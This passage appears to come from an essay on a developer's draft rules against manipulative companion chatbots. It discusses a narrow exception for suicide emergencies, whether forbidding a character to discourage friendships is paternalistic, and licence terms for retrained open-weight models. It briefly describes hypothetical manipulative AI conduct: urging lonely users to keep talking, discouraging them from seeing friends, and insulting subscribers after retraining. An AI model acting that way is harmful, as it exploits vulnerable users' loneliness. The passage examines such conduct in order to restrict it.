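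A harder case is an emergency in which someone tells a chatbot that they are about to kill themselves. A good counsellor would try to keep them talking until help arrived and might mention the people who love them. Clause (a) permits the chatbot to mention those people, because what it says is true and relevant. But clause (c) might stop it from urging the person to stay in the conversation, so the draft needs an exception for immediate danger to someone's life. The developer should keep the exception narrow, or a companion app could use it to justify urging users to stay whenever they are lonely.

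The draft isn't neutral either. It lets a lonely subscriber ask for a character who says it missed them, but it doesn't let the character discourage them from seeing their friends, even if the subscriber wants that. Someone who thinks adults should be free to choose this will reject clause (c). The developer would have to defend the clause as a judgement about what is good for people, and publishing it would at least let users see that judgement and dispute it.

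Finally, a developer can't guarantee how its model will behave after other people alter it. For an open-weight model, the rule could be limited to the version the developer released and the products it runs itself. The developer could add a use rule forbidding deployers from training the model to break these limits. The man who retrains a companion to insult lonely subscribers would then be answerable under the licence, while the developer would remain answerable for how the model behaved before he changed it.
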